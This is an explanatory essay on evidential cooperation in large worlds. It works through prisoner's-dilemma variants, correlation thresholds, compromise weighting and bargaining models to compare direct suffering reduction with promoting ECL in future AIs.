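# Reducing suffering or getting AIs to cooperate evidentially: which is more cooperative when the moral circle is uncertain

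## The choice and the argument behind it

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given aims should choose. It starts from the possibility that the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason much as we do but are too far away for any signal to pass between us, so neither side ever learns what the other did. An agent who practises ECL promotes the values of those distant agents because her doing so is evidence that agents who decide similarly will promote hers.

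A person who accepts this idea and wants there to be less suffering could devote her career to direct suffering reduction. This is work whose immediate aim is to reduce suffering, above all by preventing it on a very large scale in the future. Writers on the subject call these large-scale outcomes s-risks, short for risks of astronomical suffering. *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* gives the usual definition of s-risks as events that would cause far more suffering than Earth has seen in its history.

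Or she could go into ECL promotion, meaning work that makes AIs originating on Earth more likely to practise ECL, and to practise it well. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gave the basic reason for this option, which is that our descendants will be smarter than we are and so better at finding out what distant agents want and how to provide it. Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of ECL*, divides the work into influencing futures with aligned AI, whose aims match those its makers intended, and influencing futures with misaligned AI, whose aims do not. Finnveden adds that future actors, unlike present-day humans, will face immediate decisions about what to do with the universe.

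Reducing suffering could be more cooperative than promoting ECL, despite ECL's name. Preventing suffering may be exactly what many distant agents would want, while an attempt to promote ECL may fail, or succeed in a way that few of them care about. Comparing the two options requires knowing why ECL gives weight to other agents' values and which agents it covers.

Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, which he called superrationality. Oesterheld combined this idea with modern cosmology in 2017 under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), which later writers replaced with ECL. Johannes Treutlein began his 75-page *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* in 2018 and published it in 2023. Chi and Aldred (2024) wrote the fullest short introduction, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential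 Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that humans and early AIs correlate strongly enough with agents whose values differ from theirs. Some of this research took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), an organisation that studies how to reduce suffering, and at its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. CLR now writes in its *Overview* of the literature that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities". This gives our person a reason to work on ECL, since one more career may count for more in a field with few researchers, and a reason not to, since an organisation that shares her aim and knows the idea well now prioritises other work.

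### The dilemma against a copy

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Chi and Aldred begin with a game of this kind against an exact copy of oneself. Each player has two buttons. One adds $1 to her own payoff (defect) and the other adds $2 to her copy's payoff (cooperate). Each cares only about her own money, neither sees the other's choice before making her own, and they will never meet again. The player's own payoffs are these:

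| | Her copy cooperates | Her copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $2 | $0 |
| She defects | $3 | $1 |

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what her action causes. Her choice of button has no effect on the copy's. If the copy cooperates, defecting earns her $3 instead of $2, and if the copy defects, it earns her $1 instead of nothing. So she defects, her copy reasons the same way, and each gets $1.

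Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent ranks each action *a* by its conditional expected value, V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*), where *o* runs over the possible outcomes and U is how much she values each one. The copy reasons in the same way from the same starting point, so it is certain to choose as she does. The two outcomes in the table where the players choose differently therefore have probability zero. She expects $2 if she cooperates and $1 if she defects, so she cooperates.

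Many people feel that there is a trick here. They object that the copy was going to do whatever it was going to do, so the player has changed only her own prediction. CLR's blog post *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* replies that one could make the same complaint about a light switch. In a lawful universe nothing happens that was not going to happen, so a person who flips a switch also only acts in the way that best shifts her predictions towards her goals. This reply makes the reasoning seem less mysterious, but it does not refute the causal theorist, who can say that the switch causes the light to come on and that no such causal link connects the two players. The two camps disagree about whether that difference should matter to a rational agent.

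Philosophers lean towards CDT. Oesterheld cites a survey by Bourget and Chalmers on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has filled two boxes based on what it expects the player to choose. About 30% of respondents gave the causal theorist's answer and about 20% the evidentialist's, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with CDT. Oesterheld finds the arguments against CDT much stronger. He also notes that the case for superrationality doesn't require EDT, since it works under most non-causal theories, including functional decision theory.

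A causal theorist can justify cooperating in some cases. If she learned that someone would copy her tonight and make her play against the copies tomorrow, she would bind herself today to cooperate, because today she can still causally affect what the copies will do. But the inhabitants of distant regions are not copies of her future self, so such a commitment gives her no reason to cooperate with them.

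MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2019) argue in *The evidentialist's wager* that an altruist who is unsure which decision theory is right should act on EDT, even if she has considerably more confidence in CDT. She should hedge by giving more weight to the theory under which more is at stake, and the existence of many agents who decide as she does raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. So a person who accepts hedging between theories of rationality may reasonably practise ECL while thinking that its decision theory is probably wrong.

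### From copies to strangers

Nobody in ordinary life plays against an exact copy, so Chi and Aldred gradually weaken the resemblance. The other player might be a copy who received shoes of a different colour just before the game, then a copy made a year ago who has lived somewhere else since, then an identical twin, a randomly chosen human, a randomly chosen alien, and finally any intelligent being, including an AI. The colour of the shoes makes no difference to how anyone thinks about the buttons. Further down the list, the differences start to matter, and a player can infer less and less about the other's choice from her own.

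In this literature, correlation means the degree to which one's own decision is evidence about another agent's decision, without any causal contact. A simple measure, *r*, is the probability that the other agent cooperates if I cooperate, minus the probability that it cooperates if I defect. Against an exact copy, *r* is 1. An evidentialist should cooperate in the button game whenever *r* is greater than one half. If each player is 80% likely to do what the other does, *r* is 0.6, and cooperating is worth $1.60 against $1.40 for defecting. At 70%, the dollar figures are reversed and she should defect.

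With more players, a weaker correlation is enough to justify cooperating. Oesterheld adapts a game of Hofstadter's in which 20 people each choose, without communicating, between adding $5 to their own payoff and adding $2 to the payoff of everyone else. If all defect, each gets $5, and if all cooperate, each gets $38. A player who cooperates gives up $5 and gains 19 × $2 × *r* in expectation, so cooperating is worthwhile if *r* is above about 0.13. This is why ECL needs a large world. If enough agents make choices that are weakly correlated with ours, ECL does not need agents who mirror us almost perfectly.

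The other agents must also want different things from us, or there would be nothing to trade. The argument therefore relies on the claim that how an agent makes decisions does not determine what she values. CLR's post imagines one agent who will receive apples for pressing a button and another who will receive money. If each cares equally about the reward, they face the same problem and should arrive at the same answer. Oesterheld makes the same point with a donation game among pure sadists who play for hours of torture instead of dollars. They too get more of what they want if they cooperate. He also mentions two writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter but have quite different values. Two people are weak evidence, so the claim rests mostly on the principled argument, which shows that agents can reason alike and value different things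 but does not show how often this happens.

Oesterheld thinks that superrationality has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, and a variation on the donation game helps to explain why. On the way to post her answer, a player meets a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting these games, who tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice is now almost no evidence of theirs, so she loses her evidential reason to cooperate. We usually have similar information about the people around us, from their habits, their reputation or what they have told us. We have none about agents beyond the reach of any signal, so our own decision remains among the better evidence of what they will do.

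Cosmology supplies these agents, if anything does. Chi and Aldred describe three ways in which the world could be large enough:

- Space may simply go on for ever, in which case they expect infinitely many civilisations. If it is finite it is still many times larger than the part we can observe, but estimates of how rare intelligent life is vary so widely that it might hold too few agents for ECL to matter much.
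- On the theory of eternal inflation, our universe is one bubble among many.
- On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world contains a vast and growing number of parallel branches. Many hold people very like us, who correlate with us strongly but may largely share our values already, so that there is less to gain from them.

Any one of the three would be enough. An infinite world does create a problem, though. If the total of good and bad is already infinite, no action seems able to change it. CLR acknowledges in its post that this problem is serious and unsolved, but notes that it threatens every theory that adds up value across the world. A suffering reducer who cares about the total would therefore still face it after giving up ECL.

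Oesterheld's illustration describes our person almost exactly. Someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering lives in a region where little of it is left. She can reduce it further, for a gain of 1 to her values, or help create a happy society full of art and science, for a gain of 100 to distant agents who care about more than suffering. Elsewhere, an agent who cares mainly about art and interesting things has nearly run out of ways to make her world more interesting. Her world is also full of war, loneliness and suffering wild animals, which she could relieve while giving up little that she values. If the two think alike, the suffering reducer's decision to help is evidence that the art lover helps too, and that help reduces suffering by much more than the suffering reducer gave up. The numbers are stipulated, and real opportunities will seldom be so lopsided.

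### Giving without being repaid

In that illustration each agent happened to be able to do something for the other. ECL does not require this. Chi and Aldred give a case with three agents, A, B and C, who know that they make decisions in very similar ways. Each can either keep some money or give a larger sum to one particular other agent:

| Agent | Can keep | Or can give | Ends with, if all keep | Ends with, if all give |
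|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $4 to B | $1 | $7 |
| B | $1 | $5 to C | $1 | $4 |
| C | $2 | $7 to A | $2 | $5 |

No two of them can help each other. A can help B, for example, but B can't help A. Their physical options also differ, since A claps her hands to give, while C stamps a wheel. Chi and Aldred suggest that A should describe her choice more abstractly, as one between keeping and giving. Under that description, C faces the same choice, and A has reason to think that C describes it that way too. If A gives, C probably gives as well, and A receives $7 instead of $1. B and C can reason the same way, and all three end up better off.

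The circle needs the correlation, *r*, to be fairly strong all the way round. A should give if 7*r* is greater than 1, B if 4*r* is greater than 1, and C, who has the most to lose relative to what she receives, only if 5*r* is greater than 2. Suppose *r* is 0.3 throughout. A and B clear their thresholds, but C does not. If A works this out, she will expect nothing from C whatever she chooses, so she will keep her dollar, and B will then have no reason to give either. Agents who help one another in this way have to consider whether the arrangement is worth joining from the others' positions as well as their own.

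Ordinary reciprocity could sustain such a circle if the game went on for many rounds, with each player rewarding or punishing the one behind her. Oesterheld points out that this would be fragile, because it would fail if a single player didn't pass the response along. He also describes a ladder on which reciprocity is impossible. Players stand in a long line, and each can keep $2 or give $5 to those further down, so nobody can help the players above her. Players who don't know their positions should still give, since each probably has somebody above her who is thinking the same thing. But if they know their positions, the player at the top has nobody above her and keeps her money. The next player foresees this and may keep hers too, and so on down the line.

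This spares our person the seemingly impossible task of finding the particular agents who can reduce suffering on her behalf and working out what they would like in return. She can help whichever value systems she is best placed to help. Oesterheld allows her to exclude only agents who do not cooperate on these grounds at all. She loses nothing by excluding them, because doing so does not make anyone who practises ECL more likely to exclude her. Any narrower rule is risky, since similar agents may adopt narrower rules too.

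### Universe-wide values, partners and the moral circle

The benefits our person gets from ECL occur very far away, so ECL can matter to her only if she has universe-wide values, meaning that she cares about what happens everywhere, including places she can never reach. A commenter on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, the LessWrong version of the explainer, suggested that much scepticism about ECL comes from people who do not care much about distant events. The person who replied granted that ECL would then have less bearing on what such people should do. An alien's restraint matters a great deal to somebody who thinks that pain is bad for whoever feels it, wherever they are, but little to somebody who only wants less suffering in her own country or on Earth.

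The same test applies to the agents she might help. According to Oesterheld, they must care at least partly about states of the world, not only about their own conduct or state of mind, and their concern must extend to regions where other cooperators live. Others must be able to find out roughly what they want and have some power to provide it. Everyone must also end up better off than if each had pursued only her own goals. Few people have values that are entirely universe-wide. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would save a child from a nearby pond but give only modestly to charity, and prefer local causes when they do give. But an agent may have several concerns, and ECL can work with those that extend far enough.

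A partner is an agent whose decisions correlate with one's own and whose values therefore get weight under ECL. To address how much weight each partner's values get, Oesterheld uses a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of all the partners' utility functions. The moral circle, by contrast, is the set of beings whose interests an agent counts for their own sake. People disagree about how far it extends, and our person may well be unsure whether hers should include fish, insects or some kinds of software.

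Each group can include beings that the other leaves out. An insect may belong in her moral circle, if insects can suffer, but it can never be her partner, because it does not reason about whether to cooperate with distant minds, so her decisions are not evidence about what it will do. Oesterheld describes a character, Luca, who has potential partners outside his moral circle. Luca cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that computation alone cannot produce it. He also believes that some universes consist only of computation, and that their inhabitants feel nothing but reason about decisions much as he does. He does not care about them for their own sake, but if he can promote their values without giving up much, he has reason to do so, because this makes it more likely that other agents will promote his.

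Under ECL, the suffering of beings who cannot be partners, such as the insect, still counts to the extent that partners, including our person, care about it.

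## How to measure whether an action is cooperative

"Cooperative" can mean at least three things. It can mean avoiding harm to what other people are trying to achieve, or trading favours with people one can meet and keeping one's side of the bargain. Under ECL, an action is cooperative to the degree that it raises the compromise utility function. This report compares direct suffering reduction with ECL promotion in the ECL sense, because a person cannot trade with the distant agents whose help she hopes for, and merely keeping out of their way would do little for them.

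The three meanings often agree. Oesterheld's rules of thumb for practising ECL advise against hurting other prominent value systems for a comparatively small gain, and say that cooperators who are evenly split over an issue should stop campaigning on it. He quotes Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control cancel part of their funding and give the money to a cause both support. Such a deal harms nobody's aims, is a bargain between people who can meet, and probably raises the compromise utility function too.

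The meanings of "cooperative" give different results when an action harms nobody but wastes an opportunity. The suffering reducer in the earlier example can gain 1 for her own values or 100 for distant agents who care about art and science. If she takes the 1, she hurts nobody, but she is uncooperative in the sense that matters for ECL. The compromise may also favour an action that sets one value system back slightly, if others gain a great deal. Defining cooperation as trade gives different results again. Two campaigners who swap favours in ways that harm everyone else are cooperating with each other, yet they may lower the compromise utility function. Helping a value system that has no supporters nearby makes no sense as a trade, but it may raise the function a lot.

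Lukas Gloor, in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post he calls "half-baked and unpolished", warns against treating other humans interested in ECL as if they were the partners. Their decisions may not correlate with ours, especially where we can check what they do. He thinks we have a different reason to deal honestly with them. Cheating them may benefit us locally, but it is evidence that distant agents cheat too, and we lose more from that than we gain. Someone who only pretends to accept ECL does not have this reason to be honest.

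### Scoring an action

Let *i* stand for a value system, a set of aims that many agents may share. The score of an action *a*, its effect on the compromise utility function, is

S(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ · ΔUᵢ(*a*)

where the sum runs over the value systems of all partners, including our person's own. ΔUᵢ(*a*) is the change she should expect in Uᵢ, the utility function of value system *i*, if she does *a*. The weight *w*ᵢ is proportional to a product of three factors:

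*w*ᵢ ∝ *n*ᵢ · *p*ᵢ · *r*ᵢ

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of partners who hold value system *i*, *p*ᵢ is their average power, and *r*ᵢ is their correlation with our person. The product is a simplification that combines points Oesterheld, Gloor and Johannes Treutlein make separately.

The number of partners who hold a value system, *n*ᵢ, matters because each of them may help others and needs a reason to do so. Agents who hold the value system but never reason evidentially about cooperation do not count towards *n*ᵢ.

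Power means the resources and opportunities partners have for promoting anyone's values. Oesterheld imagines a compromise between a beggar and a millionaire that gives equal weight to what each wants. The millionaire would devote half her fortune to the beggar's wishes and get almost nothing back, so she would do better to stay out. He therefore suggests that each value system should gain in proportion to the resources its holders contribute.

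The third factor is correlation. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, divides agents with given values into those who use the same decision procedure as we do and those whose choices are independent of ours. The more likely it is that holders of a value system belong to the independent group, the less weight that value system gets. If there are enough agents, only relative weights matter, so halving every correlation doesn't change the ranking of actions. But if our person thinks that agents who share her values probably decide as she does, and doubts that other agents do, the weights shift back towards her own values, and ECL gives her less reason to change what she does.

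ΔUᵢ counts only what she brings about in her own part of the universe, not the help she hopes for elsewhere, which is her reason for using the score. This works if a value system's total is the sum of what happens in each region, as it is for someone who wants as little suffering as possible overall. It fails for someone who cares about average welfare across the universe. It also fails, in Oesterheld's example, for an agent who wants the Riemann hypothesis settled somewhere and has no use for a second proof.

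The score gives our person's own values no extra weight. Oesterheld shows this with *n* agents who all decide the same way. Each can either produce *b* units of value for herself or produce *c* units for each of *k* agents picked at random. If all choose to help, each of the *n* decisions has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting her, so she expects *k* · *c* in total. Helping is therefore better whenever *k* · *c* > *b*. If *k* is 1, she should help a stranger whenever she can do even slightly more for the stranger's values than for her own.

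### Putting utilities on one scale

The formula adds up utilities that belong to different value systems, and nothing in a utility function fixes the size of its units. Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three players who own cakes of two flavours. They decide alike but cannot communicate, and each may send cake to the others:

| | Owns | Value of a strawberry cake to her | Value of a vanilla cake to her | Value of what she owns |
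|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If they maximise the sum of these values, player 1 gets all four vanilla cakes, player 2 gets both strawberry cakes, and player 3 gives up her only cake and gets nothing in return. But the values represent only how each player would trade one flavour for the other, so 400 and 100 describe player 2's tastes as well as 4 and 1 do. If those larger values were used, she would get all six cakes, because the scale of a utility function determines its weight in the sum.

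One way to set the scale is range normalisation, which gives each value system's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. Oesterheld objects that this can strongly favour some value systems over others. Suppose one agent cares most about something that can hardly ever be achieved, while another divides all outcomes into good and bad, and nearly every decision affects which she gets. Most choices can then change the second agent's utility a lot but the first agent's very little, so the first would rarely get any help and may have no reason to cooperate.

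Variance normalisation instead scales utility functions by how much is typically at stake. It shifts each function so that its average over the available options is zero, then rescales it so that all the functions have the same variance. If options usually differ by 100 units for one value system and by 1 unit for another, those differences then count equally. Gloor notes that when people can usually do little to promote certain values, this makes it especially important to take a rare chance to help them a great deal.

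Equal variance gives value systems a similar say in decisions, but they may still gain very unequal amounts. In Gloor's idealised procedure, the partners begin with weights based on prevalence and influence. They then predict what agents who follow these weights imperfectly will do across the universe, and add up each value system's gains. They raise the weights of any that gain too little until the benefits are roughly equal. Without this last step, everyone would aim for the largest total and keep choosing the values that are easiest to promote. An earlier draft of *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* justifies equalising the benefits by saying that every value system should have an incentive to join. An agent who expects to lose from the compromise will not take part, so she will not help the other value systems.

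Treutlein constructs a case in which variance normalisation fails to provide that incentive. Each of two players can pursue her own values or do something else:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Utility for player 1 | Utility for player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues her own values | Pursues her own values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps player 2 | Pursues her own values | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Pursues her own values | Does something else | −3 | −1 | −4 |
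| Helps player 2 | Does something else | −4 | 2 | −2 |

The two utility functions already have the same variance, so normalising them does not change their relative weight. The sum of the two utilities is highest when player 1 helps and player 2 does not change what she does. Player 1 then loses 1 and gets nothing in return, because what player 2 does for her own sake is already the best she can do for player 1. A rational player 1 would therefore refuse to help. In a larger world, some other agent might be able to help player 1, but the normalisation does not guarantee this.

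### Compromise as a bargain

Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem with incomplete information, in which agents are unsure what the others want and can do. The agents can't talk to each other, so they don't actually bargain and must arrive at the same compromise independently. Similar agents could be expected to find the same rule if it follows from a few simple principles.

He keeps the weighted sum and proves that, under fairly mild conditions, partners who maximise different weighted sums always miss possible gains. Suppose our person could still turn one unit of suffering reduction into one unit of art, and a distant art lover could turn one unit of art into three units of suffering reduction. If our person gives up 3 units of suffering reduction to make 3 units of art, and the art lover gives up 2 units of art to make 6 units of suffering reduction, the world gains 3 units of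 suffering reduction and 1 unit of art overall. Such improvements run out only when everyone trades one value off against the other at the same rate. This is also an argument against favouring one's own values slightly, since similar agents would do the same and all of them would lose.

A bargaining model provides a way to choose the weights. The Nash bargaining solution, which Treutlein tentatively prefers, is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over a "disagreement point", the result if there is no compromise. The product is zero if any party gains nothing, so the solution gives every party a gain whenever that is possible. The solution also doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility, since doubling one party's utilities doubles the product for every outcome and doesn't change which outcome is best.

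In the cake example, the Nash solution gives player 1 about 2.4 vanilla cakes, player 2 about 1.7 strawberry cakes, and player 3 the rest of both flavours. The values of their holdings rise from 3, 3 and 1 to about 4.8, 6.7 and 1.9. As Oesterheld noticed, maximising a weighted sum can't single out this division, whatever the weights. Unless there is a tie, the sum is highest when each flavour goes entirely to the player who gets the most weighted value from it, so with two flavours and three players, at least one player gets nothing. The weights that fit the Nash solution, 2 : 1 : 4, make a strawberry cake worth the same to players 2 and 3, and a vanilla cake worth the same to players 1 and 3. The weighted sum is then the same however each pair splits its flavour, so the players still need the bargaining solution to choose the split.

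In the full model each agent has a type, which covers her values and her circumstances. She knows her own type and has only probabilities for everyone else's. If there are very many agents, and each type counts in the Nash product according to how common it is, one can derive the weight that an agent of type *t* should give to type *i*:

*w*ᵢ ∝ P(*i* | *t*) / *g*ᵢ

P(*i* | *t*) is her credence that another agent is of type *i* and reasons as she does, and *g*ᵢ is what type *i* gains from the compromise. The numerator reflects both the number of partners and their correlation with her. Dividing by *g*ᵢ sets the scale and also favours value systems that would otherwise gain little. The formula has no separate term for power, which matters only through what each type can achieve with and without a compromise.

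The model also shows how much depends on an agent's beliefs about others. Treutlein works through a case with two equally common types who have equal resources and can spend them on either type's values. From his formulas one can calculate each type's gain, as a percentage of what it would get if everyone pursued only their own values:

| Credence that another agent is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources |
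|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, four times the resources produce twice the value. Extra resources lose their usefulness much faster with logarithmic returns, so an agent gives up less by spending some of hers on others. In both cases, an agent who expects most others to share her values gains less from cooperating, and with square-root returns she gains almost nothing.

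Even under the Nash solution, some players may gain by breaking away and cooperating only with each other. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each if all go their own way, and the Nash solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The player with 5.67 can do little for the others, who could leave her out and get 5 each. Agents who practise ECL might form smaller groups for the same reason, and then each would have to guess which group similar agents are joining. In another example, two players would gain by cooperating but would harm a third, who benefits from their separate projects at the disagreement point. No outcome leaves the third player as well off as at that point and also keeps the other two from breaking away.

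Treutlein also assumes that all agents have the same prior probabilities, and he says that dropping this assumption might break the analysis completely. So the model improves on a plain weighted sum mainly by making explicit the requirement that everybody gains, and it does not provide weights that our person could look up.

We must also decide when to fix the weights. Oesterheld describes two agents who will each control a machine that makes cakes of a single flavour, which they don't yet know. The first values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the second has the opposite tastes. Each can send one cake to herself or 1.2 cakes to the other. If both flavours are equally likely, agreeing in advance to send every cake to whoever likes the flavour better is worth 2.2 to each in expectation, against 1.5 if each serves herself. Once they learn that the flavour is vanilla, the first agent gets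 nothing by keeping to the agreement and would rather have her own cake. Oesterheld thinks agents should commit before they find out. Gloor doubts that humans can do this for ECL, because most people already have some idea whether their values would come out ahead. A person who commits because she expects to win has no evidence that those who expect to lose will commit too.

### Two sources of gain

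Gloor traces the gains from compromise to two sources, convergent priorities and comparative advantage. A convergent priority is an intervention that several value systems favour, even if none ranks it first. Suppose there are four groups with different values. On a common scale, each group's work on its favourite project is worth 10 to itself and nothing to the others, while its work on a shared project is worth 7 to every group. Left to themselves, the groups would each work on their favourite and get 10. If all four switch to the shared project, each gets 28. Gloor's examples of possible convergent priorities are reducing existential risk and promoting consequentialist thinking about morality.

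Comparative advantage means being unusually well placed to help particular values, compared with other people. It may come from training, a job, or knowing what supporters of those values want. People often have an advantage in working for their own values, because they understand and feel strongly about them. But sometimes the best thing a person can do for the compromise is neutral or even bad by her own values. She then gives up something she values, and benefits only if ECL works and she has chosen her rule well. With a convergent priority, she gets some of what she wants even if ECL is a mistake.

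Gloor suspects that comparative advantage offers particularly large gains but that convergent priorities are harder to get wrong. A cautious person might therefore concentrate on convergent priorities, which would disadvantage value systems that share few priorities with others. Gloor also thinks it is hopeless to estimate one's advantage over agents in unknown parts of the universe, but that comparing oneself with other people on Earth is manageable and nearly as useful.

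### Why "good for most value systems" is not enough

An intervention can score highly because it benefits most value systems and still not be what everyone should do. Gloor explains this with two invented value systems. Straightforwardists have practical priorities that most other cooperators share. Complicatedists benefit little from the interventions that the majority favours, and it takes effort to work out what would help them.

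If every cooperator chooses an action that is merely positive for the compromise, rather than the best one available, Complicatedists may be neglected everywhere or even end up worse off on balance. The weights are meant to produce equal gains when people look for the best thing they can do in their own situation, which will sometimes be to help Complicatedists. A person who hears that an intervention is "good from an ECL perspective" and joins in may never check whether she was one of the few who could have helped Complicatedists.

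People can also follow a self-serving rule while believing that they follow the shared one, which Gloor calls superrationalizing. His Straightforwardists notice that crude reasoning about the compromise leads to popular interventions, which suit them, so they see no need to think harder. They assume that other agents will reason just as crudely, but agents who don't benefit from crude reasoning lack the Straightforwardists' reason to settle for it.

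Complicatedists can make the opposite mistake, giving extra weight to a danger that happens to threaten them. They worry that the compromise will overlook minorities, so they devote themselves to an even more obscure value system, Supercomplicatedism, and take this for impartial care.

Complicatedists may instead be too trusting. They support a popular intervention for the common good, though it does nothing for their own values, and reason that if they are this conscientious, whoever is best placed to help Complicatedists will be too. Gloor accepts this reasoning in theory. In practice, though, these Complicatedists have put everything into the most obvious option without asking whether they could do more for a neglected value system. If even they do this, they can hardly expect agents who benefit from the popular intervention to look further. They should work on it only if they have a comparative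 advantage in it.

Our person faces the same danger, because she starts out wanting less suffering. If she finds that her favourite option is also the most cooperative one, she may be right, but she should ask, as Oesterheld recommends for any policy decision, whether cooperators with other values would plausibly have reached the same conclusion.

### A procedure for humans

Nobody can calculate the ideal weights. Gloor proposes a deliberately simple substitute, which comes to roughly this:

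1. Consider only value systems that exist on Earth. Weight each by how many of its supporters take ECL seriously and by how much influence they have. Then even out the weights to correct for historical accidents, such as who happened to found a movement, perhaps with the help of surveys of moral intuitions.
2. Find out which interventions matter most to each value system, for instance by asking its supporters. Use chance to decide whether to study an unfamiliar one, with better odds for the more common ones.
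3. Drop or adjust interventions through which the groups would harm one another, and look for some that nearly everyone would welcome even if they are on nobody's list. Give extra weight to any value system that loses a lot from these changes.
4. Compare oneself with other people who are interested in ECL. If one comparative advantage stands out, concentrate on it. If several are plausible, choose among them at random in proportion to the weights.
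5. Keep looking for cheap ways to help the remaining value systems, for example by spending an hour each month on one drawn at random. Coordinate with others where possible, and check the resulting plan against common sense.

The random draws work only if people stick to them. Someone who would ignore an inconvenient result isn't giving rare value systems a real chance, so she should not expect distant agents to give her values one. Gloor admits that much of the procedure rests on intuition, which leaves room for bias. He hopes that people who sincerely try to be impartial will err in favour of a given value system about as often as against it. But he is unconvinced that ECL has strong practical implications.

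Leaving out every value not seen on Earth looks like the kind of narrow rule that invites similar agents to exclude us. Gloor replies that including more value systems also has a drawback. Each one brings in more agents who might help, but it also takes up some of every participant's attention, so a larger compromise isn't necessarily better. People are well placed to promote the values they know, and if distant agents reason the same way, they will promote the values familiar to them. Someone who cares about suffering loses little under this approach if that concern is familiar to agents in many other places. A value that exists only in civilisations where everyone shares it would get no help from agents who don't hold it.

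## How far other agents' decisions follow one's own

Correlation is the most disputed of the factors that set a value system's weight. Our person's choice may be evidence about the choices of agents who share her values and of agents who don't. Much of the disagreement about whether ECL should change what anyone does is about the ratio of her correlation with agents who hold other values to her correlation with agents who share hers.

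### A model with a million agents

*Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* illustrates the point with a million agents. Our person and 9,999 others share her values, and the remaining 990,000 hold values to which she is indifferent. Each agent can defect by keeping $1 for her own values, or cooperate by spreading $3 evenly over the values of all million agents. Our person's correlation is 0.002 with agents who share her values and 0.001 with the rest. So if she cooperates, each of the 990,000 is 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate than if she defects. Her values can expect the following amounts:

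| Where the money comes from | If she defects | If she cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Her own choice | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Other agents who share her values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

She should cooperate. Nearly all of the gain from cooperating comes from agents with other values, while agents who share her values provide nearly all of the gain from defecting.

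An agent's correlation with like-minded agents counts against cooperating, because if she cooperates, they probably do so more often too, and then they put less into the aims she shares with them. Finnveden gives the example of a supporter of faction A who can either fight faction B for influence or put the same effort into something both factions want. If she chooses the shared project, this is evidence that distant supporters of both factions also leave the fight. Fewer supporters of A in the fight reduces A's influence, while fewer supporters of B increases it. How far she should withdraw depends on how these two effects compare.

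The size of the correlations matters much less, provided there are enough agents:

| Agents in total | Correlation with agents who share her values | Correlation with other agents | If she defects | If she cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.002 | 0.001 | $21.00 | $30.33 |
| 1 million | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $1.20 | $0.33 |
| 100 million | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $21.00 | $30.33 |

If both correlations are divided by 100, the result among a million agents reverses, because the dollar she can keep for herself is now most of what is at stake. With 100 million agents, the figures are the same as the original ones.

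One can derive the ratio at which she should be indifferent. Suppose there are *n* agents, and a share *s* of them hold her values. Her correlation with them is *r*, and her correlation with everyone else is ρ*r*, where ρ is the ratio. If *n* is so large that her own dollar doesn't matter, defecting is worth *snr* to her values. If she cooperates, she can expect *snr* + (1 − *s*)*n*ρ*r* more agents to cooperate than if she defects. Each gives away *m* dollars, and a share *s* of this money reaches her values. Comparing the two and dividing by *snr*, she should cooperate if

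*m* · [*s* + (1 − *s*) · ρ] > 1

The condition does not depend on *n* or *r*. With *m* = 3 and *s* = 0.01, the ratio ρ has to be above about 0.33, or about 0.34 if her own dollar is counted among a million agents. When very few agents share her values, the condition is roughly ρ > 1/*m*, so a low ratio can be enough if cooperating creates much more value than defecting.

Our person can be confident that her choice goes together with the choices of some distant agents, without knowing which, even if each correlation is tiny. Oesterheld compares adding up these correlations to drawing from a box of a million balls, where each draw independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. One can be nearly certain that the box contains quite a few blue balls. She could not be so confident if 0.001 stood for a one-in-a-thousand chance that all of the agents decide as she does and a large chance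 that none do, although the expected value would be the same.

The model makes two simplifications. It counts every agent, but once our person bases her decision on ECL, her choice is evidence mainly about agents who have also thought about ECL, because her reasoning no longer resembles that of agents who haven't. This makes the relevant population smaller without necessarily changing the ratio. The model also works best if all value systems are equally common. With the same correlations, a group of only 100 agents would expect about $0.30 from cooperating and $1.20 from defecting. Unless the whole population were much larger, its members would defect and our person could not expect their help.

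### Why the ratio might be high

Finnveden's main argument for a high ratio is that the case for ECL is much the same whatever one values. He considers two groups of people who care about the long-run future. Given the facts, upside-focused values recommend creating much that is good, and downside-focused values recommend preventing what is very bad. A member of either group can read the same argument with the groups' names swapped. If she decides on the merits of this argument, and her values don't affect those merits, her decision is equally good evidence about the decisions of both groups, so the ratio is 1. Finnveden adds that people in both groups have in fact thought about ECL in similar ways.

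Oesterheld claims that how an agent reasons does not determine what she values, which supports this argument. But a high ratio also requires that agents with other values reason as our person does nearly as often as agents who share her values.

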